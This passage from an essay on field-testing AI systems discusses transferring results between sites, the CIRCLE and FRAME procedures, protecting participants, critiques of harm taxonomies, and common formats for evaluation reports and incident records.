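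The case study describes only one partner and doesn't report how many relevant articles each model missed, which may matter more to a group that wants to find every prosecution. Still, the researchers could not have learned from any standard for text classifiers that a lower false positive rate was the wrong goal here. Staff at Pregnancy Justice could reasonably accept the errors because they wasted only the staff's own reading time. In Amsterdam, officials chose the threshold but the errors harmed welfare applicants, so the officials' tolerance for false positives was a much weaker justification for accepting them.

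### Whether results carry to another site

Another group tracking the same prosecutions might prefer a short list with no background reading. If results depend so heavily on the user and the setting, a field test in one place may be a poor guide to results in another, and a common method could give people false confidence that the results will carry over.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-stage procedure for testing AI in the field. Evaluators ask people in the setting what concerns them, plan how to observe it, run the test, analyse the results, explain them to the people who must decide, and keep monitoring. In the paper's example, a school worries that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot. The evaluators define over-reliance as deferring to the chatbot instead of using one's own judgement, then look for signs of it, such as changes in how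 teachers review material.

Suppose two schools use that definition, and teachers accept the chatbot's lesson plans without checking them 10% of the time in the first school and 60% in the second. Neither figure predicts what will happen in a third school. But because both schools counted the same thing, the third knows what to count and can ask what the first did differently. This benefit is more believable than a result that holds everywhere, though more modest. The example is imaginary, and the procedure still needs to be shown to work in real schools.

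### Cost and risk to participants

Field tests need recruits, supervision and people to read the conversations. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues acknowledge that many teams could not sustain this work alone. Under FRAME, sponsors would pay for large tests whose results other organisations can use. This would help a small town more than telling it to build its own laboratory. But sponsors would also help to design the scenarios and would get more detailed results. FRAME plans to publish only some headline indicators, so a town that hadn't paid might not see the result for people without a settled address.

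Automation could also cut costs. NIST wants to partly automate annotation once it has validated the manual process. Under FRAME, a language model would label the same material as the human reviewers. Keeping both sets of labels is sensible, because simulated patients poorly predicted what real people did in the chatbot trial.

A realistic test can also harm the people taking part. ARIA and FRAME use proxy tasks and the usual protections for research on people, and NIST requires approval from its research protections office before enrolling anyone. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues add that red teamers who may see violent or abusive material need psychological safeguards. These measures make testing acceptable, but they limit what evaluators can learn. No responsible evaluator would let someone recovering from anorexia follow a chatbot's diet advice to see whether she relapsed. For people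 like her, evaluators must rely on invented profiles, advice from clinicians and reports of harm after release.

### Whether societal impacts fit a common list

Evaluators usually start from a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm to look for. In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that such lists are bound to be incomplete because harm depends on the application and the place. They also argue that some impacts can't be measured on a common scale, and that whoever writes the list gains power over which harms count.

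Berman and colleagues' best example is language technology. A developer might find that its model works badly in an Indigenous language and collect more recordings. The model would then do better on a shared measure of fairness. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, than about getting better software. No formula for trading accuracy against control would settle this, and the developer is the wrong party to choose one. Berman and colleagues therefore want affected communities to have a say in governing and monitoring systems before anyone relies on predictions of harm.

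*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers. About 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, while only 25% assessed how users interact with the output (some measures fell into more than one category). Many measures had no clear link to the people who experience the harm and no guidance on what score should cause concern.

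Supporters of field testing accept part of this criticism. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues say that even feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal effects on democracy or the economy. The school procedure also begins with local concerns instead of a fixed list, although someone still has to decide whose concerns to collect. Berman and colleagues think taxonomies can be useful to communities that already have a say, and they leave the practical details of their alternative to others. A community overseeing a system will need evidence about what the system does. The objection is much stronger against adding different harms into one societal score than against a shared way of recording each harm.

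### Common methods and local decisions

The parts of a field test that don't depend on local values are the easiest to standardise. A common protocol could cover how to recruit and protect participants, when to assign them at random, how to train annotators and how long to follow people. NIST has outlined a possible international standard of this kind, a general framework for designing tests of specific systems. The draft European risk standard could refer to such a protocol in its clause on real-world testing.

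Reports could follow a common format too. Each should state who took part, what they were trying to do, any overall score, the results for each group, the number of people behind each figure, and which groups nobody tested.

Incident records also need a common format. Schwartz and colleagues noted when designing ARIA that reports of AI incidents often lack detail about how the harm happened and to whom, and that organisations rarely release their own records for research. A standard record could include the system's version, settings and output, what the user did next, and what happened to the people affected. Towns could then find out whether others had seen the same problem without publishing anyone's name.

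The people in each setting still have to decide which outcomes matter and how much error is acceptable. A town might accept some delay in ranking households if the model misses fewer urgent cases, while Pregnancy Justice preferred extra reading to a shorter list. Local people also have to decide who takes part in that decision, because a standards committee can't know that the town has a refuge. A standard can require the town to record whom it asked and what they said. If the record names only housing officers, an inspector or councillor can tell the town to go back and ask the residents.
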